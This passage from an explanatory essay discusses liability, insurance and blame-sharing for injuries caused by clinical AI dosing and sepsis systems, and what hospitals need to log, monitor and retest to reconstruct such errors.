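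Developers are also well placed to insure against rare injuries. If one recommendation in 100,000 causes an injury that costs $500,000, the average cost is $5 per recommendation. At 4 million recommendations a year, the developer's system would cause about 40 such injuries, enough for an insurer to estimate the cost and for the developer to include it in the price. A physician who received 1,000 recommendations a year would see such an injury about once a century.

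The developer's insurance may not be enough, because a software error can injure many people at once. If a faulty update harmed one patient in each of the 200 hospitals, the claims would total $100 million. A policy with a limit of $10 million would pay only 20 of those claims in full. Whether insurance is "adequate", as the AMA demands, therefore depends on how many hospitals use the product as well as the cost of one injury.

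Whether somebody can pay matters most to the patient. Suppose a court awards her $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the hospital, 40% to the developer, which is bankrupt, and 10% to the physician. In England she could recover the full sum from the hospital, which would then bear the developer's share. In some American states each party pays only its own share, so she would receive $600,000.

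The best arrangement for this case would let the woman claim the full amount from either the developer or the hospital, and the two would divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. The physician should contribute only if there was reason to doubt the advice, such as a date on the screen or a nurse's warning that the woman had stopped passing urine. Developers may object, correctly, that strict liability could raise prices or keep useful systems off the market, and a system that prevents many more injuries than it causes would then do less good. Requiring proof of a defect limits this problem, since a developer would not have to pay merely because reasonable advice turned out badly.

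### What hospitals need to monitor and log

These arrangements work only if someone can reconstruct what happened. The hospital's record should show the advice, the physician's response, which result the system used, when the laboratory took the sample, when the system received the result and whether a newer one existed. Without the times, the developer can blame the hospital's link, the hospital can blame the software, and the woman may be unable to prove either claim.

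Hospitals should also monitor the data going into a system, since injuries are too rare to serve as a warning. Suppose the dosing system makes 100 recommendations a day, and two of them normally use results more than a day old. After a network change, 15 do. Staff who count old results would notice within a few days. If one in 1,000 recommendations based on old results injures a patient, there would be only about one injury every two months, and staff might blame it on the illness or the drug.

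Hospitals also need to keep checking a system after they buy it. Becker's Hospital Review recommends retesting it on a schedule and after any important update or change in how staff use it. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA adopted a similar policy in June 2026, calling for yearly reviews and for audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. The FDA already lets device makers make some planned updates without a new application each time, so hospitals' contracts should require notice of those updates.

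*Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic hospitals, reports that a sepsis system at the Cleveland Clinic identified 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. It attributes these results to local testing before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards. The figures come from the clinic, and a comparison with older tools can't show how much of the improvement came from monitoring rather than better software.

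Small hospitals may lack the staff to do all this. Developers could do part of it for them by comparing data from many customers. If 30 hospitals reported outdated kidney results after the same update, the developer could warn its other 170 customers before anyone was hurt. This requires hospitals to share fault reports and developers to pass them on, even though both may fear that the reports will be used against them in lawsuits.

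Hospitals in the EU should keep these records well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum. Under the product liability directive, patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.
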